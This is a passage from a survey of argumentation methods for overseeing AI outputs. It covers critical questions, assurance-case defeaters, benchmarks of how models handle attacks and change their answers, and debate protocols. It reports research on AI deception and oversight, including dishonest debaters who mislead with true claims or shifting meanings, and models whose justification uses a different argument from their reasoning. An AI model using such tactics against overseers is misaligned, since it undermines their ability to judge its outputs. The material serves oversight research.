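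A gain this small could also depend on how the answers were graded. GPT-4o graded answers and was also one of the five models tested, and the researchers gave it further instructions when it marked an answer down for being wordy.

The method has two weaknesses for finding objections. The model that made a mistake also checks whether its own logic is valid, and Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong plans pass the check, especially with weaker models. The threshold also only counts favourable answers, so a plan can pass with seven of them even if the eighth answer is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. In ASPIC+, that objection alone would defeat the argument.

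The eight questions are also the same for every argument. Yu and Zenker, whose work Castagna and colleagues discuss, combine general questions with ones specific to each argument scheme, and organise their list around attacks on premises, inferences and conclusions. Someone has to identify an argument's scheme before using the specific questions.

Later work has asked models to write questions for a particular text. In *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), human reviewers rejected questions that introduced a new topic, criticised a position the speaker did not hold, or would fit any argument. An overseer could waste time on the first two kinds because they have no target in the argument. Most of the questions in Critical-Questions-of-Thought are of the third kind.

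*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) collected about 5,000 questions with human annotations, tested 11 models and found that the task was difficult for them. In a competition on the same task that year, *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025* (Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan, 2025) had a model fill in the template of one of Walton's schemes before it wrote any questions, then choose the three most helpful. The winning entry, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), used two small open models, one to propose questions and one to select among them. Separating proposing questions from selecting them makes sense for oversight too, since an overseer with time for three questions needs good ones more than a long list. However, the competition evaluated only the questions, and a person who asks a good question may still fail to recognise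 a bad answer.

*TRACE* scores how well a record covers the critical questions of its scheme. It says that naming the scheme makes criticism "systematic rather than improvised". Coverage shows whether somebody addressed each standard weakness, but it depends on having picked the right scheme, and an argument can fail in a way that no standard question covers.

### Nine models under questioning

The largest test of critical questions discussed here concerns moral reasoning. In September 2026, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer (*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*). Because there was no answer key, they measured how well each model could defend whatever verdict it reached.

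The protocol has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers keep two texts, the reasoning that came before the verdict and the justification that the model presents to the user.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text, usually from a list of thirteen, and rewords that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions, separately for its reasoning and its justification.
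4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the defence.

The scores follow the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria for a cogent argument. Its premises must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. The judges applied all three criteria to each answer, then to the defence as a whole. They scored each criterion as not met, partly met or fully met.

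Each cell in the results is one judge's scoring of one defence. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 cells, but OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, which removed 400, and refusals and technical faults removed another 22. A cell counted as a failure if the judge gave the defence the lowest level on at least one criterion. Of the remaining 6,778 cells, 18.2 percent were failures.

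| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Failures | Judges disagreed about a failure | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.5% | Not measured |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 4.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 2.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 29.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 1.3% | 78.5% |
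| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 3.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 4.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 30.3% | 58.0% |

Claude and Llama account for 68 percent of the failures, and without them the failure rate is about 8 percent. Part of Llama's result is an artefact. Llama often failed to follow the format that separated reasoning from answer, so the software divided its output wrongly before the judges scored it.

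Almost no defence failed on relevance, and few failed on acceptability. Most failures were due to inadequate grounds or a defence that was insufficient as a whole. Claude's defences were insufficient overall in 51 percent of cells, and Llama's individual answers had inadequate grounds in 47 percent. The premises mostly survived, and the weakness was in the step from them to the conclusion, which is where an overseer would look for an undercut.

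Defences with weak grounds were almost as long as those with the strongest grounds, with medians of 738 and 767 words, so short answers do not explain the failures. The weak ones did use more words such as "might" and "perhaps", at 1.3 percent of all words compared with 0.9 percent in the others. Models mostly qualified their claims under questioning. When the judges rated how steadily each model held its position, only 2.1 percent of cells received the lowest rating, for contradicting or abandoning the original argument.

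### Is it a fault to qualify a claim?

Henselmans and colleagues cite Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe, who described two opposite ways an arguer can make a discussion pointless, by backing away from every commitment or by never giving way to a strong objection. They see the first fault in their results, because conditions appeared only after the questions and usually without retraction. But they accept that their scores cannot distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one. Searching for explicit concessions such as "you're right" did not resolve this, since 97 percent of the defences contained none.

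An overseer should often welcome a qualification. Suppose a coding agent says that a patch is safe, but when asked which platforms it tested, says that the patch is safe on Linux. The new claim is weaker but more accurate, and the overseer can now see what remains to check. The qualification becomes a problem only if the agent still recommends merging the patch everywhere. Training models to score well on the present criteria might teach them to defend their first claim too stubbornly. Henselmans and colleagues themselves propose tests in which the affected party can accept or reject a concession.

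Another concern is that the same models served as judges and subjects. Claude chose the schemes, wrote the questions and scored its own defences. GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for overall sufficiency about as often as Claude did, which Henselmans and colleagues find reassuring. But the two judges disagreed about failures in 29 percent of Claude's cells, so the overall rate is more trustworthy than the verdict on any one defence. GPT-5.4 also judged its own defences and had the lowest failure rate. Claude agreed on 99.5 percent of those cells, so self-favouring does not explain the low rate, though it could still have raised GPT-5.4's average score.

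Across all models, the judges agreed on 89.6 percent of defences, and people settled the rest. Much of that agreement could occur by chance because failures were uncommon. Two judges who each failed 18 percent of defences at random would agree about 70 percent of the time.

### Reasoning and justification compared

The judges scored the defence of the reasoning behind a polished justification slightly higher than the defence of the justification itself on almost every criterion. The largest gap was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there was no clear difference in the relevance of individual answers.

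The comparison favoured the reasoning because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending its justification. Reasoning was also 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification for most models. Length alone cannot explain the reasoning's higher score, since Claude's reasoning was available only as a summary shorter than its justification and still scored better. The extra information could easily account for a gap this small.

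The change of scheme between reasoning and justification is more useful to an overseer. Depending on the model, the two used the same scheme in only 58 to 80 percent of dilemmas. In at least a fifth of dilemmas, then, a model appeared to justify its answer with a different kind of argument from the one in its reasoning. The most common scheme, which weighs actions against values, fell from about 72 percent of reasoning to 67 percent of justifications, while argument from consequences rose from about 8 to 16 percent. Claude classified all the texts, so some of the mismatches may come from inconsistent classification, but random inconsistency is unlikely to double one scheme's share.

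The critical questions depend on the argument scheme. If a model based a decision on a rule but justified it by its consequences, an overseer would ask whether the predicted harm is likely, and the answer might have no bearing on the decision. An outside overseer cannot check for such a switch when developers encrypt or summarise the model's reasoning.

Henselmans and colleagues conclude that these models do more than imitate moral argument, because imitation should fail when someone challenges specific steps. That inference can be undercut, since critical questions are standard and public, and a fluent model could learn to answer them well regardless of how it reached its verdict. The researchers note that the same models fail other tests of whether their moral verdicts are coherent. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answers, the study cannot show whether critical questions help an overseer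 tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

### How safety engineers record doubts

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices often have to submit an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe or has some other required property. The engineers want the argument accepted, so their reviewers have the same problem as an AI overseer. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) adds that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias, and recommends vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence.

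Their method records each doubt as a "defeater" attached to the part of the argument it concerns. The term is broader here than in argumentation theory because it includes doubts that turn out to be unfounded. A defeater can target a claim, a piece of evidence, an inference or another defeater, and it can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody investigates, the software treats the targeted part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim.

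If an investigation confirms a doubt, the engineers have to change the argument or perhaps the system, unless they accept the flaw as a small residual risk. If it refutes the doubt, for example with a second defeater aimed at the first, the original argument stands. The refuted doubt stays in the file as a comment, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer. Overseers could benefit from such a record when they review many similar AI outputs.

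These rules are stricter than grounded semantics in that an unexplained suspicion is enough to block a claim, whereas in Dung's framework only an argument can. Bloomfield and colleagues can allow this because they do not try to decide who is right while a doubt is open. Their software only shows which parts of the case are still in dispute. They leave the systematic search for doubts to separate work, and compare it to the hazard analysis engineers already do on physical systems.

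### Building confidence by elimination

Eliminative argumentation centres on the search for objections. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposed that confidence in a claim should grow as reviewers identify and remove reasons to doubt it. Reviewers look for three kinds of reason. Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, this rebuts the claim. If Tweety is a bat, this undermines the premise. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, this undercuts the inference, because the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain.

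Goodenough and colleagues' longer example concerns the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. A design review that found an ambiguity would rebut the claim, as would user mistakes caused by one. The engineers have a review that found no ambiguity and logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues then ask what could be wrong with each piece of evidence and with the inference from it.

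| Remaining reason for doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The review covered an outdated design | Undermining | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Too few trials took place to reveal every ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| The users were not typical | Undercutting | Open |
| The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Open |

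The engineers have eliminated four of six doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6, read it as "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon. The count includes only the most specific doubts, since these replace the general ones they came from. 4|6 is not a fraction, and it does not mean that the claim is 67 percent likely to be true.

On this view, a successful test doesn't support a claim until somebody explains which doubt it removes. For example, passing tests may remove doubt about whether a coding agent's patch breaks familiar behaviour, but leave open whether any test runs the changed function. Listing the doubts first exposes this gap, which a reviewer who starts from the test results may never notice.

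The software company BlackBerry QNX adopted the method for the 2018 safety certification of its operating system, after years of using other kinds of assurance case. The company says that doubting the structure of the argument as well as the evidence appears to make a case "more honest", but this is a user's impression and doesn't show how many faults the method finds.

### Why the count can mislead

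The method's count drew criticism. In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) traces the notation i|n to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it for a ranking. Cohen's example was the zoologist Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch varied the shape and smell of a food source to see whether these, rather than its colour, guided the bees back.

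Cohen ordered such tests by importance, and each included all the variations of the tests before it. A hypothesis that passed the fourth test had therefore also passed the first three, and had better support than one that passed only the first three. Doubts about a keypad have no such order, so one engineer could eliminate the four least important of the six doubts and another the four most important, and both would report 4|6.

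Graydon also objects to arithmetic on these numbers. A ranking shows which hypothesis has more support but not how much more, so adding or averaging ranks has no clear meaning. Cohen had considered and rejected counting the tests a hypothesis passes, partly because one test can matter more than several others together. He also thought intermediate ranks from different fields were not comparable. Graydon recommends giving the newer measure a different name and telling engineers and regulators that it still needs careful study.

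The count in the keypad example is easy to change. If a reviewer splits "the users were not typical" into separate doubts about their age and their eyesight, 4|6 becomes 4|7, though nobody has learned anything. If the engineers add ten trivial doubts and answer them all, it becomes 14|16. An AI system could produce such doubts in seconds, so an overseer should not accept a high count as evidence of a thorough search.

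Goodenough and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They say that the total is less interesting than the remaining doubts, because these show why confidence is incomplete and where further work might help. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise hold in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. A specific doubt, such as "we have not tested typical users", is more useful to an overseer than a total of 4|6.

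A list of open doubts is limited to those somebody has thought of. The slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) state the ideal that an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt". The earlier paper more realistically says that reviewers can always find more doubts and have to stop when further ones no longer seem credible.

Language models could extend the search for objections. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses models to review assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims, evidence and lines of argument as labelled elements. Its prompts require a model to describe each problem, give the label of the element it affects and suggest a solution. Because lines of argument have labels too, a model can object to an inference as well as to a claim or a piece of evidence. The label shows a reviewer where to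 look, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the objection is sound and what it would defeat. Models that propose doubts are likely to make the same mistakes as models that write critical questions, so reviewers should first check whether the argument contains the claim that a doubt disputes.

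## How well models and people tell the kinds of attack apart

An overseer who mistakes an undercut for a rebuttal may reject a sound patch instead of asking for better tests. The writer of an objection therefore has to identify which part of the argument it attacks, and the reader has to work out what still holds if the objection is right. Researchers have tested language models on both skills, mostly with formal puzzles. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people react to exceptions and counterarguments, though seldom with these three kinds of attack in mind.

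### Finding where a claim's support fails

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems based on ASPIC+, across twelve tasks. In six tasks, the model analyses a set of premises, rules and rankings, for example by working out which claims survive. In the other six, it adds rules, premises or rankings to change which claims survive. A program computes or checks the answers. A second, independently written program agreed with the first on the status of every claim under grounded semantics.

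The diagnosis task comes closest to what an overseer needs. The model receives a claim that is not justified and has to list every point at which its support fails, with the attacker and the kind of attack. If something attacks the attacker without success, the model also has to name the rule that saves it. One item concerns a claim called im1. The names have no meaning, so the model cannot rely on what it knows about the world. The correct answer is that im1 is overruled, for these reasons:

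| Where the support fails | Attacker | Kind of attack | What saves the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise fl4 | Premise −fl4 | Undermining | No explanation required |
| Rule so1 | Rule ze6 | Undercutting | Rule si5 |
| Conclusion cs7 | Rule vo7 | Rebutting | Rule pu0 |

The item includes both fl4 and its negation as premises but ranks the negation higher, so the negation defeats fl4. It also ranks vo7 above the rule that leads to cs7. Another argument attacks ze6, and the model has to detect that this attack fails.

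The table below gives results in percent for five models at their highest reasoning settings. In the "Building an attack" task, the model has to change the theory so that a justified claim becomes overruled.

| Model | All twelve tasks | Diagnosis, fully correct | Diagnosis, partial credit | Building an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 57.5 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9 | 60.8 | 94.1 | 54.2 |
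| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 50.8 | 88.2 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39.2 | 50.0 | 92.3 | 27.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 13.3 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved twice as many problems overall as Qwen3.8 27B but was only slightly better at diagnosing why an existing claim had failed. Its score for diagnosis was lower than its near-perfect score for building attacks.

### Why partial credit can mislead

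The gap between partial and full correctness comes from the scoring. For items like the one above, the partial score is

0.60 × failure points + 0.15 × status + 0.25 × explanations of what saves the attackers

The status part is 1 or 0. The other two parts are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's entries that are right with the share of the required entries that it included. Suppose a model gets everything right about im1 but leaves out pu0. It has given one of the two explanations, for an F1 score of about 0.67. Its partial score is then 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.67 ≈ 0.92, although the answer still counts as incorrect.

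Leaving out a failure point is the worse error for an overseer. A claim is overruled only when every argument for it fails, so an overseer who learns of only two of three failures may think the remaining argument still supports the claim. The stricter score is therefore the better guide for oversight.

Deveci and colleagues sorted 1,878 failed diagnoses from 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Of these, 76 percent contained a wrong judgement and 22 percent were correct but incomplete. This breakdown does not show how often a model found the right target but chose the wrong kind of attack. Such mistakes may be rare, because knowing the target is enough to identify the kind. The low scores are therefore better evidence that models have trouble tracing a dispute than that they confuse the kinds of attack.

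In another task, models had to give the status of several claims under grounded semantics. Accuracy fell with longer chains of reasoning in 19 of the 20 combinations, and in 16 of them models did worse on claims whose correct status was "undecided". A cautious overseer should withhold judgement on those claims, and a model that labels them "accepted" or "rejected" would hide an unresolved objection.

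Results also varied with the method of ranking arguments. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 93 percent of problems under the last-link ordering and 72 percent under weakest-link, the better default for factual claims. The researchers generated the two sets of problems separately, so the ordering may not explain the whole difference. On diagnosis, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse under last-link, scoring 28 percent compared with 73 percent under weakest-link.

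### Training a model to attack

Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding answers that the program accepted. Its success rate on problems kept out of training rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. Most of the gain came from construction, which rose from 24.4 to 80.0 percent. The analysis tasks rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 percent, even though the model could earn partial credit during training on four of them, including diagnosis.

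An example shows what the construction tasks reward. A model has to overturn a claim called au0 and establish its negation. The claim follows from lq4 by a strict rule, so ASPIC+ does not allow a direct rebuttal. One accepted answer adds two strict rules:

- gv9 → −au0
- gv9 → −ji8

The theory already contains gv9 as a premise, so the first rule establishes the negation. The second rule undercuts ji8, an earlier defeasible rule in the support for lq4, and so removes the support for au0. This is a correct use of undercutting, but neither new rule has to be believable. An equivalent objection in a patch review would be that the agent wrote the patch on a Tuesday and that patches written on Tuesdays are always unsafe. A high score therefore shows that a model understands how attacks work in ASPIC+, but not that it can find true objections.

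Training also did little to improve the model's performance on outside tests of belief revision. Belief-R tests whether models withdraw an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it, and the model almost never did so before or after training. Its accuracy on the LogicBench questions about reasoning with exceptions fell by two points. Developers who train a critic this way should test its judgement separately, because it may learn to produce attacks much more reliably than it evaluates them.

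These results come from one training run with one model. The benchmark also left out Claude and OpenAI's proprietary models, which include some of the strongest systems. Almost all its tasks use symbols, while overseers usually work with prose.

### From symbols to prose

Tests in ordinary language cover more kinds of text but cover attacks in less detail. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks. Several require the model to decide whether one statement attacks or supports another, but none requires it to classify the attack as undermining, undercutting or rebutting. In the closest task, the model is given a reason, a claim and two possible warrants, and must choose the warrant that connects the reason to the claim.

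The best of eleven models, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average overstates its performance, because a fifth of it comes from a measure of how closely generated text resembles a reference text, on which every model scored about 0.8. Without that measure, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.57. Its lowest score, 0.48, was for judging the quality of arguments. The models are no longer current, but even a perfect score from a newer one would not show that it can tell an undercut from a rebuttal, because the tasks don't require it to.

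A model must recognise that an argument's inference has exceptions before it can see that the argument is open to undercutting. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on general statements such as "birds fly", which remain true even though penguins don't. One question asked whether "adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have a driving licence" defeasibly support the conclusion that Mary isn't an adult. The expected answer was yes, although the premises don't prove the conclusion.

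Several models did well on such questions, but most either failed to separate defeasible from deductive inference or treated the general statements as if they had no exceptions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 points among models that scored above 75 percent without it. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but a model with this weakness could label "tests pass, so the patch is safe" as a strict step, which would rule out undercutting attacks on it.

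### When models change their answers

A successful objection should change the verdict. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether it does, using conversations about invented things such as Kitylus. Each conversation gives some rules and a claim, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model gives a verdict on whether the claim holds. In the conversations about default rules, it also classifies the fact as strengthening the claim, weakening it or having no effect.

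The researchers compared the model's accuracy, when it had just accepted the claim, between cases where the next fact supported the claim and cases where it weakened it. Of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, 17 showed a statistically significant bias towards the existing answer. On default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5 percent of the weakening facts.

Some models labelled objections correctly but often failed to change their verdicts accordingly. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 percent of weakening facts as weakening but gave the right new verdict in only 20 percent of these cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85 and 15 percent. This is a good reason to have a fixed rule compute the verdict instead of the model, as ArgLLMs and ABDA-NL do.

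When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the fact's effect before asking about the claim, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on weakening facts fell from 97 to 26 percent. A form that makes critics label an attack before considering the claim might therefore produce worse labels.

Reasoning before answering nearly removed the bias in Qwen3 32B, cutting its gap on default rules from 67 percentage points to less than one. Reasoning does not remove the bias in every model, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and had a gap of 67 points on the same rules. GPT-5-mini had almost no gap on inheritance rules, which pass a property from a category to its members.

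A second experiment found the opposite weakness. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 2,052 exam questions in 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. To minimize social pressure, they did not say that anyone disagreed.

The most stable model, Qwen3.5 35B, abandoned 17.5 percent of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3 percent. The length of the argument mattered much less than which model received it. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by seven points on average. Across the models, the rate was 21 percent in elementary mathematics and 81 percent in moral disputes, where answers are harder to check.

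Both experiments tested GPT-5.1. It almost never revised its answer correctly after a weakening fact about default rules, yet it abandoned 23 percent of its correct exam answers when it read an argument for a wrong one. This may be because the exam arguments stated a rival conclusion, while the weakening facts left the model to work out what followed. If so, models may give too much weight to rebuttals and too little to undercuts, which offer no rival conclusion. But the experiments also differed in their questions and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

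Neither experiment settles how well models tell the kinds of attack apart. Every challenge on the exam questions was a rebuttal, and Sadhu and colleagues' labels record whether a fact weakened a claim but not which part of the argument it attacked. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test whether good arguments correct wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for stability but be useless to an overseer with a sound objection. Both studies mostly ran models without extended reasoning, so their figures may overstate the problem for the strongest current systems.

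### How people react to a possible exception

*Suppressing Valid Inferences with Conditionals* (Ruth Byrne, 1989) reports an experiment on how people handle exceptions. Participants read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay to write. They then chose between three conclusions: she will study late, she won't, or she may or may not.

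| Additional sentence | Answers that she will study late |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library | 96% |
| If the library stays open, she will study late in the library | 38% |

A reminder that the library might close made most people withdraw the conclusion, while a second reason to study made no difference. The experiment was small, and each percentage was based on about two dozen answers, but later studies have reproduced the effect.

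The reminder works much like an undercut, because it suggests a circumstance in which someone with an essay to write would not spend the evening in the library. But some participants may have stopped believing the original conditional, in which case the reminder attacked a premise. The answers are consistent with both explanations.

Nobody told the participants that the library was closed. Merely mentioning an exception removed more than half of their conclusions, although the formal theory would require an argument that the exception applies. A critic could therefore get correct claims rejected by listing things that might go wrong. This is another reason to require evidence for some challenges, as Walton and Gordon do.

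People can also doubt more than an error gives them reason to. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite psychological research in which people often resisted applying one general rule to something they knew was an exception to another. In one of their examples, Fido is an exception to the rule that dogs have four legs, but that is no reason to doubt that he is hairy, as dogs generally are. Similarly, an overseer who finds one false claim in an agent's report might distrust claims that don't depend on it. That can be sensible if the error shows that the agent is careless, but not if the error's cause could not have affected the other claims.

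### Reinstatement and acceptance in people

In the patch example, answering the coverage objection fully restored the argument from the passing tests. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan et al., 2010) tested whether people also regain full trust in an argument once an objection to it is answered.

In one example, the first argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The attacker replies that the battery is working because it was changed today. The defender answers that the garage was closed today, so nobody can have changed the battery. In two small studies, participants' confidence in the first argument fell when they read the attack and rose when they read the defence, but not to its original level.

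It could be reasonable for trust to recover only partly, since the defence might itself be wrong. But this puts an honest AI system at a disadvantage, because an unfounded objection can leave some doubt even after a good answer. In the car example, every reply undermines the argument before it by denying a premise, so the example does not show whether trust recovers as much after somebody answers an undercut.

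Rahwan and colleagues also studied cases in which two defenders contradict each other but either would defeat the attacker. As in the ice-skating example, preferred semantics accepts the original argument and grounded semantics does not. Participants' ratings fit preferred semantics better.

Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume got mixed results on the same question. In their 2018 study, which included group discussion, preferred semantics predicted people's judgements better than grounded semantics did, and so did CF2, a rule that treats odd and even cycles of attacks alike. In 2019, they used twelve larger sets of three to eight arguments each, showed participants a diagram of the attacks, and found that grounded semantics and CF2 were the best predictors. Some participants seemed to follow a simple strategy that matched grounded semantics, while others followed a more demanding one closer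 to CF2.

These results suggest that some overseers will be surprised when a system leaves a claim undecided, so the system should show which unresolved conflict caused this. The results do not make grounded semantics a worse choice for oversight, because a rule can be sensible without matching what people do.

People's judgements also give a reason to let overseers rebut strict conclusions, as ABDA-NL does. Yu, Xu and Liao (2018), in *Structured Argumentation: Restricted Rebut vs. Unrestricted Rebut*, found that people's evaluations fitted unrestricted rebuttal better than the restricted version in ASPIC+. However, allowing these rebuttals can lead to contradictions that the restriction prevents.

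### Comparing the three attacks directly

None of these experiments compares undermining, undercutting and rebutting on AI outputs, and no other published study appears to. It is therefore unknown which kind overseers judge most accurately, or whether naming the kind helps them.

A direct test could use coding agents' reports on patches already known to be good or bad. Each overseer would see a report with one objection and decide whether to merge the patch, hold it for more evidence or reject it. Hold and reject must be separate options, because an overseer who understood an undercut would hold the patch, while one who mistook it for a rebuttal would reject it. Half of the objections should be unsound, so that an overseer can't do well by believing all of them. To measure how much labels help, the test would name the kind of attack for some overseers and show others the same objection without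 a label.

Existing benchmarks could supply much of the material. The paperless-ngx tests that passed even when the function did nothing would provide a sound undercut, and the SymPy patch that failed for subclasses would provide a sound rebuttal.

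## How debate protocols narrow a dispute to one step

An overseer with a list of objections still has to judge each one, and some may be as technical as the output itself. Debate aims to leave the overseer with a single small claim to check. Two AI debaters repeatedly narrow the argument to a disputed part, and the overseer judges whatever remains at the end.

### From a long argument to a small question

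*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI agents, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins.

In one example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The agents follow this one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and the judge takes its outcome as evidence of how a full discussion would have gone.

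*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could check a large change to a program. Bob, who is reviewing Alice's code, claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input to show that it doesn't. Bob disputes a single step of the trace, a call to a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up a version number instead of reading the whole change.

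The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that one lemma contains the first mistake. Alice and her opponent argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to one logical inference. A judge can sometimes see that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what the technical words mean. If Alice loses on that inference, she cannot move on to another lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

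The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes shows why that might be true. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and after 20 splits a single number remains. The judge only has to check the addition and test that number for primality, instead of testing about a million numbers.

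Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P, for which the time needed grows no faster than some power of the question's length. A judge who checks evidence from one AI system can reach NP. A judge of a debate can reach PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses the fact that any such question q has the form

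∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can force a win exactly when her answer is right. In that case, she has an opening statement x₀ and a further statement for every reply Bob might make, until the judge H accepts her answer.

The theorem assumes that the judge is never wrong about the finished debate, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy. The assumption about computing power matters most for finding weak steps. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half contains the error, and the obvious way to find out is to count the primes himself.

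### The three attacks as debate moves

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in late 2019, turned the game into explicit rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims. They may then object to particular claims or to the overall structure of the other's argument. One objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Each of the three attacks has a place in these rules:

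| Bob's move | Attack | In the patch example | Subject of the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| He disputes a supporting claim | Undermining | Some tests did not run | Whether every test ran |
| He accepts the claims but denies that they support the answer | Undercutting | No test runs the changed function | Whether the tests bear on the patch |
| He defends a rival answer | Rebutting | The patch is unsafe because the patched build crashed | Whatever Alice disputes in Bob's argument |

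A debate protocol needs a separate place for undercuts, which are objections to an inference rather than to its premises. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe dishonest debaters who made only true claims that together suggested something false. An honest opponent who had to dispute one of the claims had no false claim to choose. The researchers therefore attached a further question to every argument, asking which answer is better given the claims in that round. The honest debater can then make that question the subject of the next round.

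A successful attack also does more damage in debate than in ASPIC+. In ASPIC+, a claim with three independent arguments survives the defeat of one. In Irving and colleagues' game, Bob wins if he exposes one flaw, however many arguments Alice has given. This keeps debates short, because Alice cannot answer an objection by pointing to her other arguments. But it is a poor test of a conclusion that rests on several pieces of weak evidence, any one of which could be wrong without weakening the conclusion much. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice overstated her confidence in it.

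### Holding debaters to what they said

Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles that confuse most non-experts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid giving a precise answer and steer the conversation away from weak points. Fixed rounds reduced this evasion but revealed that debaters could also change what their words meant.

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" might mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. If it means the ice alone, displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the tub overflows. If it includes the air, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could therefore answer an attack on the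 premise by saying that the phrase meant only the ice, and an attack on the inference by saying that it included the air.

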